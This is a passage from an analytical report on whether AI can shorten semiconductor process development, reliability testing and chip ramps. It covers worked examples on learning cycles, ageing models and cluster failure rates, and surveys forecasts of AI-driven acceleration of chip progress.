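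Some recent work still relies on software checks alone. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports a plasma-etching recipe that meets its targets, with an etch depth of 2,255.5 nanometres in an allowed range of 2,250 to 2,750. This is only 5.5 nanometres above the minimum, so ordinary variation on a real wafer could leave some holes too shallow.

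Light blurs and distorts very small patterns, so engineers use software to alter the shapes on the mask until the pattern prints correctly. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language model edited the recipe for this software, checked the effect with a commercial tool and recorded what it learned from each trial. On both layers tested, its largest error in the position of a printed edge was smaller than that of any of the seven other methods. If the improvement carries over to silicon, it could sometimes let a team avoid ordering new masks and repeating a full pass.

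The clearest test on a real machine involved X-ray mirrors instead of chips. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language-model agent read a laboratory's calibration records and wrote recipes for a machine that deposits thin films. The mirrors alternated layers of ruthenium and carbon, and the aim was to get each pair's thickness within 3 percent of the target. The first attempt, based on the laboratory's existing calibration, missed by 20 percent. After measurements, the agent corrected its deposition rates and reduced the error to 2.26 percent, then to 0.79 percent after another round.

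Needing only two rounds of feedback is impressive, but the test covered just four specimens, and people made some of the decisions. Correcting a deposition rate from a measured thickness is also much simpler than finding an unknown fault. The laboratory's records were incomplete and partly out of date, and the researchers logged 16 ways the agent's connection to the machine could fail. A fab that wants to use agents would probably face both problems on a larger scale.

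Some researchers expect much more. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review, predicts that engineers will run most experiments in simulation and use a few real wafers mainly to check the results. There seems to be no published case yet of AI reducing the number of full-length learning cycles on a new chip process.

### Why data are scarce when a process is new

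Machine learning works best with many examples of the same thing, but a new process provides few. Miyaguchi and colleagues point out that engineers try many recipes at once during development, so there may be only one wafer for a given combination. If engineers compare three recipes at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible combinations, and 787 wafers could cover at most 1.3 percent of them. The IBM method therefore treats similar recipes as partly interchangeable. The method has less relevant data when a step uses a new type of machine or material.

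Another reason examples of defects stay scarce, according to Wong, is that there are few wafers early in development, and by the time there are many, engineers have removed most of the defects. The data also go out of date, because after each fix the earlier wafers come from a process the fab no longer runs. A model that fully captured how a defect affects a device would need three-dimensional images of the insides of many devices, which Wong considers almost impossible to collect.

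Secrecy makes the data shortage worse. Chip makers keep data on their newest processes to themselves, so outside model developers and competitors cannot train on them. Stöckermann and colleagues could not release their fab data for commercial reasons, so other researchers cannot check their results on the same fab. Miyaguchi and colleagues kept some labels and scales off their charts. Secrecy probably also favours large manufacturers, since TSMC can learn from thousands of products and a new foundry such as Rapidus has hardly any.

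Simulation can supply the missing examples, but it includes only the physics that its makers already know. In 2019, Wong's group trained a model on simulated diodes made of gallium oxide, a new material for power devices. The model accurately worked out the structure of other simulated diodes from their electrical behaviour. Given measurements from real diodes, it predicted absurd results, such as layers metres thick. The real devices had noise and defects that the simulation left out.

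The group got more sensible answers by adding noise to the training data, or by reducing each electrical curve to four main features before giving it to the model. With noise alone, the model could place a measured diode's temperature in roughly the right range but not predict it accurately. These methods can keep unknown physics from distorting a model's predictions, but they do not identify that physics, which is often what engineers most need to learn about a new device. A simulation of Intel's early high-k films would probably not have included the tiny pockets that trapped charge, because Intel's team did not yet know about them.

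### Has AI shortened a ramp?

No chip maker appears to have publicly attributed a shorter ramp to AI. TSMC and Intel did not credit AI in their explanations, described earlier, of progress on N2 and 18A. The gains that companies attribute to AI or automated scheduling are for particular machines or for throughput, and most of the reports come from the firms that sell the software.

This is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. A manufacturer that gained an advantage from AI would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Even a company that wanted to prove that AI had helped would struggle, because each node ramps only once, and the next one differs in its transistors, machines and customers as well as its software.

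Chip makers were using automated scheduling and machine learning before N2 and 18A reached volume production, so those ramps probably already include some of the gains described here. A forecast that applies the full gains to today's ramp times would count that portion twice.

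## Can AI or lower requirements shorten reliability testing?

Engineers can end a 1,000-hour life test early if they can predict its result from the first hours, or if customers accept less proof of reliability. Machine learning could help with the prediction. Chipmakers and their customers decide how much proof to require, and operators of AI data centres already accept failure rates that a car maker would reject.

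### How an ageing model works

Bias temperature instability, the slow rise in the voltage needed to switch a transistor on, roughly follows a power law:

ΔV = A × tⁿ

ΔV is the rise after t hours of stress, and engineers fit A and n to their measurements. Suppose a transistor has drifted by 20 millivolts after 1,000 hours, and its circuit fails when the drift reaches 50 millivolts. If n is 0.20, the circuit will fail after about 98,000 hours, or 11 years. If n is 0.25, it will fail after about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years. At 100 hours the two curves are only 1.4 millivolts apart, so a small error early in the test can more than halve the predicted life.

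A machine-learned model makes the same kind of forecast from more information. It can use a device's dimensions, temperature, history of applied voltages and early drift to predict its later drift or time to failure. It can also learn from thousands of devices at once and capture effects that a simple curve misses, such as partial recovery while the voltage is off.

A flexible model can fit its training data closely and still give absurd forecasts beyond it, so developers build in physical laws. Some fix the general shape of the ageing curve and train the model to learn only the curve's parameters and small deviations from it. Others add a penalty during training when a prediction breaks a law. *A Physics-Guided Transformer Framework for Electromigration Analysis in Multi-Segment Interconnects* (2026) does this for the mechanical stress that electromigration builds up in a wire. It penalises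 predictions in which the stress differs between the two sides of a joint between segments, or the flow of atoms violates the physical conditions at the ends of the line.

### Models that replace a simulator

Most published models of chip ageing save computing time by learning to imitate a physics simulation. *Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on nearly 10,000 simulated samples. The network predicts a transistor's current at 50 gate voltages after a given period of stress, with an average error of 1.27 percent. Each prediction takes about 3 milliseconds, which is around 17,000 times faster than the simulator.

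The simulated stress lasted at most 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, and the transistors had gates 90 to 180 nanometres long, much longer than those on a modern chip. The network also takes the density of damage at the edge of the insulating film as an input, so something else, normally the simulator, has to predict that damage first.

In *Accelerating Reliability Analysis for Aging and Self-heating using Machine Learning*, Mohamed and Amrouch use a neural network to predict each transistor's drift after ten years from the voltages applied to it in use. The network was about 94 percent accurate on a 2,790-transistor circuit that multiplies and adds, and 93 percent accurate on a smaller adder. They obtained the ten-year reference values by running physics models for a short period and extrapolating, so the network reproduces any error in the extrapolation.

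Such a tool is still useful to chip designers. Foundries keep their ageing models secret, so designers assume the worst case and add a guard band, which is spare time in each clock cycle that lets the circuit slow down with age without making mistakes. A better forecast for each transistor could make the guard band smaller, but it would not shorten the oven test, because engineers still have to measure how real transistors age.

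### Forecasts from real devices

Gencer, Xhafa and colleagues (2025), in *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)-Based Modeling of Negative Bias Temperature Instability (NBTI)*, trained a neural network on measurements from a 40 nm test chip. It was very accurate within the range of its training data, and they describe its results beyond that range as promising. An earlier network, in *Using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network to Predict Negative-Bias Temperature Instability* (2021), was trained on simulated data and could forecast up to twice as far as those data ran.

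*Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (Fébba, Callahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government laboratory's test of a gallium oxide diode that senses hydrogen. Software chose each new combination of temperature (350 to 550 °C) and hydrogen concentration, favouring conditions where its model was uncertain. At first it could choose only conditions under which, by a cautious estimate, the diode would keep working properly. Only one measurement in that phase fell below the safety limit, and the team traced it to a faulty set of readings. The software then deliberately relaxed the limit so the team could see how the diode degraded.

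The team forecast the diode's current with this formula:

log(current) = B − A × [1 − exp(−(λt)^β)]

B is the starting level, A is the total drop the device eventually reaches, λ is the speed of ageing and β controls how gradually the curve flattens. B, A and λ vary with temperature and hydrogen, and a statistical model adds corrections. Trained on about the first 133 hours, it forecast the current past 1,000 hours for a diode from another batch. It captured the levelling-off at all four hydrogen concentrations, but its predicted current was too low late in the test at 200 parts per million.

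The test was not blind, because the AI agents that helped design the formula had access to the 1,000-hour data. The formula also assumes that the damage levels off, so it could not have predicted a sudden failure at 800 hours. In measuring the diode's age, it counts an hour at 350 °C the same as an hour at 550 °C. Even so, this is a rare case in which researchers used a real device to check a forecast that reached seven times beyond its data.

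### A faster test without AI

Breakdown of an insulating film is harder to forecast than drift, because the film may give little warning. Engineers traditionally hold many samples at constant voltages and wait for them to break. This destroys every sample, and TU Wien's *How reliable is my computer chip?* says usable data can take months. The university, working with IBM and the National University of Singapore, recommends raising the voltage steadily until the film breaks, and repeating the test with the voltage rising at three or more different speeds.

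To see how minutes of testing can replace months, suppose that a film lasts K / Vᵐ seconds at a constant voltage V. A rising voltage uses up the film's life faster and faster, and the film breaks when the fractions used add up to one. If the voltage rises by r volts per second, that happens at

V_break = [K × (m + 1) × r]^(1/(m + 1))

Suppose the film breaks at 3.00 volts when the voltage rises by 0.01 volts per second, and at 3.17 volts when it rises ten times as fast. Then the power-law exponent m is about 40, and the slower test takes five minutes. Repeating the test at a third speed can show whether the power law holds.

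The method still relies on a long extrapolation. At half the test voltage, the film should last 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as long, and if m were off by 1, that figure would double or halve. Engineers also need many samples of different areas, since a larger film has more weak points. TU Wien proposes the method mainly for choosing between materials during research.

Machine learning can help interpret test results. In *Semantic autoencoder for modeling BEOL and MOL dielectric lifetime*, Yan, Wu and colleagues trained a network to separate the randomness of breakdown from differences in film thickness, which make some samples break down sooner. Adding the leakage current measured before any stress improved the model. This is encouraging because a factory can measure leakage without destroying anything.

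### The example of batteries

Early prediction has a longer record in batteries, which age by different processes but are easier to run until they wear out. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson et al., 2019) used data from the first 100 charging cycles to predict the life of lithium-ion cells that lasted from 150 to 2,300 cycles. By convention, a battery's life usually ends when it can hold only 80 percent of its rated charge.

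*HyBattNet* (2025) gives that model's typical error as 214 cycles and claims 181 for its own model, using only the first 30 cycles of test data. The two figures may average the errors differently, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the newer model needs much less test data. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) reports an average error of 7.2 percent for designs new to its model, using the first 50 cycles from about half of the prototypes.

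Chip makers can't simply copy this, because a battery's voltage and current show its condition on every cycle, while a chip may work perfectly until a wire fails. The battery models are also built to predict a typical cell's life to within several percent, whereas a chip maker cares most about the first few failures in 10,000. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) warns that even among batteries, different materials and operating conditions can produce very different early behaviour, so data from one kind of battery may be misleading about another.

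### What a shorter test can't rule out

A model that forecasts a known kind of ageing can shorten the part of a test that measures that ageing. The rest of the test is meant to expose failures that nobody expected.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new device has a fatal flaw of an unknown kind. A clean result from a 1,000-hour test that would reveal the flaw half the time cuts that chance to about 5 percent. A clean result from a 133-hour test that would reveal it one time in ten cuts it only to about 9 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the known ageing over the other 867 hours would leave it at 9 percent, because the forecast doesn't test for unknown flaws.

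A second failure mechanism can make a lifetime forecast wrong. In one set of tests on silicon carbide power modules in *Failure-Mechanism Transferability of Cumulative-Damage Features for Health State Estimation* (2026), the voltage across the modules rose slowly as cracks spread beneath the connecting wires, then jumped each time a wire came loose. A model trained only on the slow rise would have predicted too long a life, but it could still have triggered an alarm at the first jump, when the measured voltage departed from the forecast. Such alarms may be the best use of these models on a new device, because engineers could stop the test and examine the part while the damage was fresh.

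### Which part of the statistics a model can replace

A model can improve the estimate of a life test's acceleration factor. In the earlier example of a 10 FIT target, an activation energy of 0.3 eV instead of 0.7 eV raised the number of chips needed 12-fold. Learning which value applies could cut the number of chips to a twelfth, or show that the test needed 12 times as many.

A model can also supply a prior, meaning evidence carried over from similar products. Meeting that 10 FIT target takes 92 million device-hours of normal use without a failure. If an earlier version has run for 50 million device-hours without failing and engineers count half of them, the new version needs 67 million more. Engineers judge how much to count by how similar the products are, and for a wholly new device they should count almost none.

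Neither AI nor lower requirements remove the need to sample rare cases. *SMART* (2026) uses a model in which each transistor's film contains a random number of defects that trap charge. If transistors have ten active defects on average, about one in four million will have 30 or more. A chip with a billion transistors would contain about 250 of these, and the slowest of them may determine when the chip fails. A forecast accurate to 1 percent for the average transistor could miss them.

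Software may be able to direct testing to the chips that need it most. Siemens' *AI-guided reliability diagnosis for 5 nm and 7 nm automotive process* describes a model that predicts the reliability of wafers while they are still in the fab. Siemens sells such software and so has an interest in promoting it, but if the predictions prove accurate, a chipmaker could reserve burn-in for suspect wafers.

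### Asking for less

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, may not need to last ten years, because operators replace them with more efficient ones. A shorter design life reduces the oven time needed to simulate it. The table assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV, an oven at 125 °C, continuous use and no acceleration from extra voltage.

| Design life | Oven time if the chip runs at 55 °C | Oven time if the chip runs at 85 °C |
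|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 days | 374 days |
| 5 years | 23 days | 187 days |
| 3 years | 14 days | 112 days |

Accelerators run hot and are rarely idle, which cancels much of the benefit of requiring a shorter lifetime. Five years of continuous use is as many hours as ten years at 12 hours a day.

Makers can also gain reliability by running a chip more slowly at a lower voltage. In the breakdown example, where m was 40, a 5 percent lower voltage would make the film last about eight times as long. That margin would cover a large error in the acceleration factor, but the lower voltage might not slow failures that have other causes.

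Spare circuits raise yield, and any left over after manufacturing can replace parts that fail in use. Nvidia's A100 processors can swap out faulty rows of memory and contain some errors before they spread. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a university computer called Delta, found that these mechanisms limited the effect of serious memory errors about 71 percent of the time. In one case containment failed, and the error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the processor closely enough to reset it.

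On-chip monitors are small circuits that track a chip's ageing. A common type passes a signal around a ring of switches, which slows down as its transistors age. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review, describes models that predict the ageing of a chip's slowest circuits during use, so that the chip can change its operating point in time. A maker with monitors in every chip could ship with less proof of reliability and watch for problems in use. In an article listed by Semiconductor Engineering, proteanTecs, which sells monitors, makes a similar case for predicting errors in AI hardware. Monitors that detect gradual slowing would probably miss a film that breaks suddenly.

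Limited early release lets customers do some of the testing. If 10,000 chips ran for a month without a failure, the maker could claim a failure rate below about 125 FIT at 60 percent confidence, without assuming an acceleration factor. But a month of use would not show whether the chips would wear out in their third year.

Some requirements may become stricter. A keynote speaker at TestConX (2026), a chip-testing conference, suggested that most AI and high-performance chips may need burn-in during production or special high-power life tests. If each accelerator draws a kilowatt, a life test of the usual 231 chips would draw 231 kilowatts for six weeks, and the equipment would have to remove that heat.

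### What cluster operators put up with

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), or about one every three hours. Meta traced 220 of them to the GPUs or their memory, a rate of about 10,000 failures per billion GPU-hours. A standard life test with no failures implies an upper limit of 51 to 614 failures per billion device-hours (FIT) for a chip at 55 °C. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a GPU module contains many chips and often works again after a restart.

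Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, because it saved the state of the run regularly and restarted from the last copy. If each save takes δ minutes and interruptions come every M minutes on average, saving every τ minutes wastes a fraction of about

δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is time spent saving, and the second is work lost since the last copy. The total is smallest when τ is √(2δM), where it equals √(2δ/M). With M at 186 minutes and an assumed one-minute save, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the waste is 10 percent. Four times as many interruptions would double the waste to about 21 percent, not counting restart time. An operator might accept that to get a much faster chip a year sooner.

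Failure patterns differ between sites. *Story of Two GPUs* covers two and a half years of errors on 1,168 Nvidia GPUs and finds memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. At Meta, memory caused about half as many interruptions as other GPU faults. The two counts use different definitions and partly different GPUs, so neither can safely be used to predict failures in the next generation.

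### Warranties and silent errors

Failures also cost the maker money. Suppose a company sells a million accelerators at $30,000 each with a three-year warranty. An extra 1,000 FIT would cause about 26,000 of them, worth nearly $800 million, to fail under warranty. The company might pay that, out of $30 billion in sales, to start selling a few months earlier. But if a wear-out fault killed every unit in its second year, the company would have to replace all of them. A maker can therefore relax its standards more safely for random failures than for wear-out.

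Restarting from a saved copy works only if someone notices the failure. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and the codes that protect memory may not catch a mistake in the arithmetic. Ageing can cause such mistakes, because a circuit that has slowed beyond its guard band may pass on a result before it finishes the calculation. A maker that trims the guard band or the ageing tests therefore risks more of these errors.

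*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that silent data corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks. Meta's 54-day run had six such errors, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that the hardware faults behind them are becoming more common as chips approach nodes below 5 nm.

The size of an error doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected faults into a model during training. Some large errors faded as training continued, while others biased later updates and did lasting damage. Operators can run every calculation twice and compare the results, but that halves the cluster's useful output. Checking only selected calculations takes less computing but lets some errors through. Meta's count of six silent errors includes only those its engineers found.

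## How much faster would development be if AI did all the thinking?

Published estimates of how much AI could speed up the chip industry range from slightly faster output growth to chip projects that take a third of the time. Much of the gap exists because forecasters are predicting different things.

### New technology

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development and its abilities rise very quickly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how chips could contribute if AI did all the research and design work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies. Better chips would run more AI, which would design better chips. Each round would still take months to fit the new technology into factories and many months to print a stock of chips. Forethought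 allows about three months to train a new AI model and years to build new fabs. It expects AI to shorten these delays as it improves.

Those delays are realistic for a new design on a working process, since ordinary wafers spend about four months in the fab and up to six weeks in packaging. Fitting a new device into a factory takes longer, about 22 months for Intel's high-k transistors. Forethought accepts that basic materials science can take a very long time to reach chips, but considers it a smaller source of progress than chip design and ASML's research.

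It also estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. New devices would presumably have to provide most of the improvement beyond 100-fold. The time needed to develop them therefore matters more for the later, larger part of Forethought's forecast than for the start.

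In the companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate whether each round of improvement would come faster than the last. Historically, computing power per dollar doubled about five times for every doubling of research and development on hardware. They assume that thinking makes up 60 percent of that effort, which reduces five to three. They then double the figure because more computing also allows more capable models, and lower it to about four because good ideas get harder to find. Any value above one means acceleration. They describe their work as a rough research note and estimate about a 65 percent chance that chip technology alone could sustain acceleration.

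The 60 percent step treats thinking and physical experiments as partly interchangeable. In the standard economic formula for this, a thousandfold increase in thinking has the same effect as a 63-fold increase in both thinking and experiments, because 1,000 to the power of 0.6 is about 63. But if ten wafer runs have to happen one after another, extra thinking can't replace them, and the gain soon levels off. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI can reduce the number of runs.

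### More chips

An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States is more cautious in *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The engineer defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer guesses that such AI would make growth in chip output 20 to 30 percent faster. The industry's output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7, and output of the most advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2 percent instead of 14. After three years, output of the most advanced chips would be only 8 to 11 percent higher than without such AI.

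The engineer lists several things that AI could not speed up much. An EUV scanner takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. Leading-edge fabs have also needed one to two years of wafer runs to raise yields, and AI would speed up only the analysis between runs.

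The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in this list of bottlenecks but calls the growth figures a guess. The post also gives ASML's output of EUV scanners, which are central to the argument, as 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. Most of the limits apply to building and equipping fabs, so a company could develop a new device on an existing line without running into them, though it would still need the wafer runs.

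### New designs

Shibo Chen, an architect at the AI processor designer Tenstorrent, expects many chip projects to take six to nine months (*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, 2026). Chen writes that fixing a design problem now often takes days, when it once took weeks or even a quarter, and that test chips are starting to come back in days instead of months.

The article gives no data and does not specify whether the six to nine months include manufacturing. If they do, ordinary wafers and packaging would take more than five of those months. Priority lots and quick packaging would take about two months, leaving four to seven for the design if the chip works the first time. No published cycle time is short enough for a leading-edge test chip to come back in days. Chen may be thinking of simpler processes, or of reprogrammable chips that imitate a design.

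Other reports from 2026 support part of the claim. Levytam (2026), in *Former Apple Chip Architect Says AI Cuts Months From Early CPU Design*, reports that Nuvacore has cut its early processor research from 7–12 months to 2–3, though its first processor is still in development. According to Báo Gia Lai's *AI giúp Nvidia rút ngắn thiết kế chip*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that AI now adapts the company's cell library to a new process overnight, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. A cell library is the set of small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Dally added that AI cannot yet design a complete processor.

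A whole project speeds up much less than its fastest stage. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, uses a simple sum to show this:

new time ÷ old time = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

Each w is one stage's share of the original time, each s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is the extra time people spend managing and accepting the AI's work. Wang's values for all of these are assumptions. In the central case, engineers write the design four times as fast and check it twice as fast, but fabrication speeds up by only 3 percent, so the project takes 32 percent less time. The cautious and optimistic cases give reductions of 14 and 50 percent.

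Wang argues that avoiding a second attempt could save more than speeding up any stage. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded on first silicon. A failed attempt can require new masks and another trip through the fab. Fewer failed attempts would help a new design in much the same way that fewer learning cycles would help a new device.

These forecasts could all be right, because designers could finish a chip in half the time even if the process it uses took years to develop and the fab's output barely changed.

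### An illustration for a new device

The formula N × L + Q gives a rough estimate of how long a new device would take to develop. As an invented example, suppose the device needs ten learning cycles, each of which has to wait for the result of the previous one. Each cycle takes four months in the fab and two months of analysis, and final testing takes six months.

| What changes | Calculation | Months |
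|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × (4 + 2) + 6 | 66 |
| Analysis takes no time | 10 × 4 + 6 | 46 |
| Analysis takes no time, and half as many cycles | 5 × 4 + 6 | 26 |
| The same, with 50-day wafers | 5 × 1.6 + 6 | about 14 |

If AI eliminated only the analysis time, development would be 1.4 times as fast. AI that worked at ten times human speed would cut the total to 48 months, and AI that worked at a thousand times human speed would save only two more months.

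Halving the number of cycles saves another 20 months, but only if AI makes better choices as well as faster ones. The last 12 months of savings come from moving wafers through the fab faster, which requires priority lots or a different kind of fab. Thinking accounts for a factor of at most 2.5 in the overall 4.6-fold speed-up.

The next table varies the number of cycles. It gives the total in months, with six months of final testing throughout.

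| Dependent cycles | Four-month wafers, two months of analysis | Four-month wafers, no analysis time | 50-day wafers, no analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 126 | 86 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 46 | 22 |
| 5 | 36 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 11 |

Halving the number of cycles always saves more than halving either the fab time or the analysis time, because it halves the total time spent on both. In the 66-month case, it saves 30 months, while halving the fab time saves 20, halving the analysis time saves 10, and halving the final testing saves 3. Halving the final testing saves the most only if that testing takes longer than all the cycles together. In the last column of the table, that happens when the number of cycles falls to three.

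Several of the assumptions are generous to AI. Part of the analysis is physical work, and if that takes one of the two months, removing the thinking leaves 56 months instead of 46. Halving the number of cycles may also be too hopeful. The Lam etching contest suggested a saving of about a fifth of the rounds, and that was for a single process step. Cutting the cycles by a fifth, to eight, and removing all analysis time gives a total of 38 months.

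The starting point of 66 months may be too long. Development teams already use priority lots, so a cycle might take 50 days in the fab and three weeks of analysis. Ten such cycles plus final testing take 29 months. If AI eliminated the analysis and half the cycles, development would take 14 months, about half as long. Intel's high-k process took about 52 months to go from good transistors to a product on sale, which is between the two starting points.

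If a device fails its reliability tests and this adds a year to both schedules, the shortest case rises from 14 months to 26, and the speed-up over the original schedule falls from 4.6 times to three.

The illustration also leaves out the search for a device worth developing. Engineers do much of that work on single capacitors and transistors, which they can make quickly, so thinking probably takes up a larger share of the time. If the search takes three years and half of that is thinking, removing all the thinking from the search and the ten cycles would cut the total from 102 months to 64, making development 1.6 times as fast.

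### What a minimum time does to the feedback loop

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calls the time for one cycle of a feedback loop the loop's generation time. His examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography.

In a model from 1985, AI supplies all the labour that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs on machines that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the model predicts infinitely many doublings.

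If no doubling can take less than 14 months, the result is very different. Computers double in speed after two years and every 14 months after that, so the third doubling comes four months after the four-year mark. Ord shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum. It can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last.

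In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software because hardware improvements typically depend on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". Their coauthors include Davidson and two of the founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The team adds that nobody has direct evidence of how much slow processes would hold back even software, where a single training run can take three months.

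Chip development times would matter more if software progress stalled. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI quickly makes its software about a thousand times more efficient, and then software progress slows. Further progress has to come from chips, and is slow at first.

### Could simulation replace wafers?

A simulation that could predict how a wafer turns out might remove whole cycles. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* describes faster tools the company developed with Applied Materials. A calculation of how electrons behave in a material took five days on 64 processor cores and now takes about two hours on one graphics processor. Simulations of the shape a process leaves on the wafer run up to 35 times as fast.

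These figures measure computing time. If a team spent a week of every cycle running simulations, making the simulations instant would save ten weeks out of 66 months. The larger benefit would come from trying thousands of options before making any wafers, if the simulations were accurate enough to find the faults.

Suppose a device has ten hidden faults, and each would add one cycle to development. A simulator that catches five of them in advance leaves five cycles, and one that catches nine leaves one. If each wafer takes four months to make and analysis takes no time, development would take 26 months with the first simulator and 10 with the second. Even a perfect simulator would not shorten development to less than 10 months, because the maker still needs real wafers for the final tests.

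The Samsung engineer doubts that simulation can replace running wafers. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and several different causes can produce the same defect. Sometimes no sensor records the signal that would reveal the cause. Some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. The engineer would reconsider if AI could accurately predict yield without running wafers.

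These objections seem strongest for yield, which depends on dirt and drifting machines as well as device design. They are weaker for the physics of a single transistor, where simulations already helped Intel's high-k team, so AI with good simulators would probably save more time in the early search than in getting a complete process to work.

### Choosing devices that are easier to make

AI could also look for devices that need few cycles, even if they perform less well. Forethought expects developers to start with the quickest improvements, such as new designs that don't require refitting a factory.

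A simple comparison shows why that could work. Suppose device A triples performance but needs 20 dependent cycles, while device B raises performance by 50% and needs five. If wafers take four months and analysis takes no time, A takes 86 months and B takes 26. A company that developed three devices like B, one after another, would finish in 78 months with 3.4 times the original performance, and it could start selling the first device after 26 months.

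Chip makers have followed this strategy for decades, so past rates of progress already include some of the benefit. It is one reason the FinFET was not adopted for 22 years. The strategy also depends on engineers continuing to find easy devices, and they can't easily predict how many cycles a device will need because that depends on faults they have not yet seen.

AI would only have to rank devices by difficulty, though, not predict every fault, and a device made from familiar materials on machines the fab already owns will usually be easier. This objection is therefore stronger than the one about simulation. If Forethought's estimate is right, up to 100-fold improvement might be possible before anyone needed an unfamiliar device, and the long development times described here would not hold AI back until then.

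### Many lines at once

A rich developer could pay for many lots, or many development lines, and test combinations of remedies in parallel. Suppose a device has ten faults, each hidden until the one before it is fixed. The table shows how many lots a team would need in each pass to test every combination of remedies for the next few faults.

| Faults settled per pass | Passes for ten faults | Lots per pass, three possible remedies each | Lots per pass, two possible remedies each |
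|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 243 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 59,049 | 1,024 |

Going from ten passes to five takes relatively few wafers, and development teams probably do something like it already. Settling everything in one pass with three possible remedies per fault would take about 1.5 million wafers, or 16 months of the N2 capacity that Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to have at the end of 2026. With two remedies per fault, it would take about 26,000 wafers, or nine days of that capacity. Better thinking therefore makes parallel work far less expensive by leaving fewer remedies to test, and a company with both money and good AI could gain much more than a company with only one of them.

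Trying options in parallel fails if the right remedy isn't among them. Intel's trapped charge came from how it deposited the films, so testing more high-k materials would not have fixed it. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that, in research generally, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide up the most valuable problems.

Money may be better spent on several different devices. Suppose each of ten candidates has an independent one-in-five chance of needing only five cycles. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If analysis took no time and wafers took four months, a company that developed all ten would probably have a device in 26 months, but it would also pay for the other nine. Candidates that share a material or a process step would tend to fail together, which lowers the odds.

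New lines also take time to build. The Samsung engineer estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, and that EUV scanners take 12 to 18 months to arrive once ordered. A development line is smaller, but a company that waited until AI could do all the thinking before ordering machines might lose much of the time it hoped to save.

### Early signs for forecasters

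A new device has to pass several public milestones before it can affect the supply of computing power for AI. The table shows how long before volume production each milestone came, or is due to come, in recent cases.

| Sign | Time before volume production or first sale |
|---|---|
| Working memory test chip | 22 months for Intel's high-k process, about two years for Tri-Gate, at least 30 months for N2 |
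| Risk production | Up to eight months for Intel 18A, about a year planned for TSMC's A14 |
| Completed reliability qualification | The same year for N2, the following year for N3X |

If development continues at the pace of these intervals, a device that nobody has yet built into a large working memory array is unlikely to be on sale within about two years. A record-breaking single transistor is at a much earlier stage, and the table doesn't show how long development takes from there.

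AI could shorten the time between a working memory array and the first products. For high-k, that took 22 months, enough for about nine priority-lot cycles. Without the time spent on analysis, nine cycles would take 15 months and five would take eight. Forecasters who expect AI to halve the number of cycles should therefore treat a working memory array as a sign that products could be less than a year away.

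Published reliability data are a less dependable sign of how close a device is to being ready. Intel's papers on the ageing of its high-k transistors came out in 2008 and 2009, after the processors had gone on sale, so a lack of published data is only weak evidence that a device is far from ready. Lifetimes measured at several temperatures and on large arrays from more than one lot are stronger evidence that it is close, especially if a foundry's customers have also accepted the data.

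The Samsung engineer suggests watching fab construction and equipment orders, which show up years before extra chips do. Equipment orders would also reveal a device that needs an unfamiliar machine, but they would give little warning if AI chose a device because existing machines could make it.

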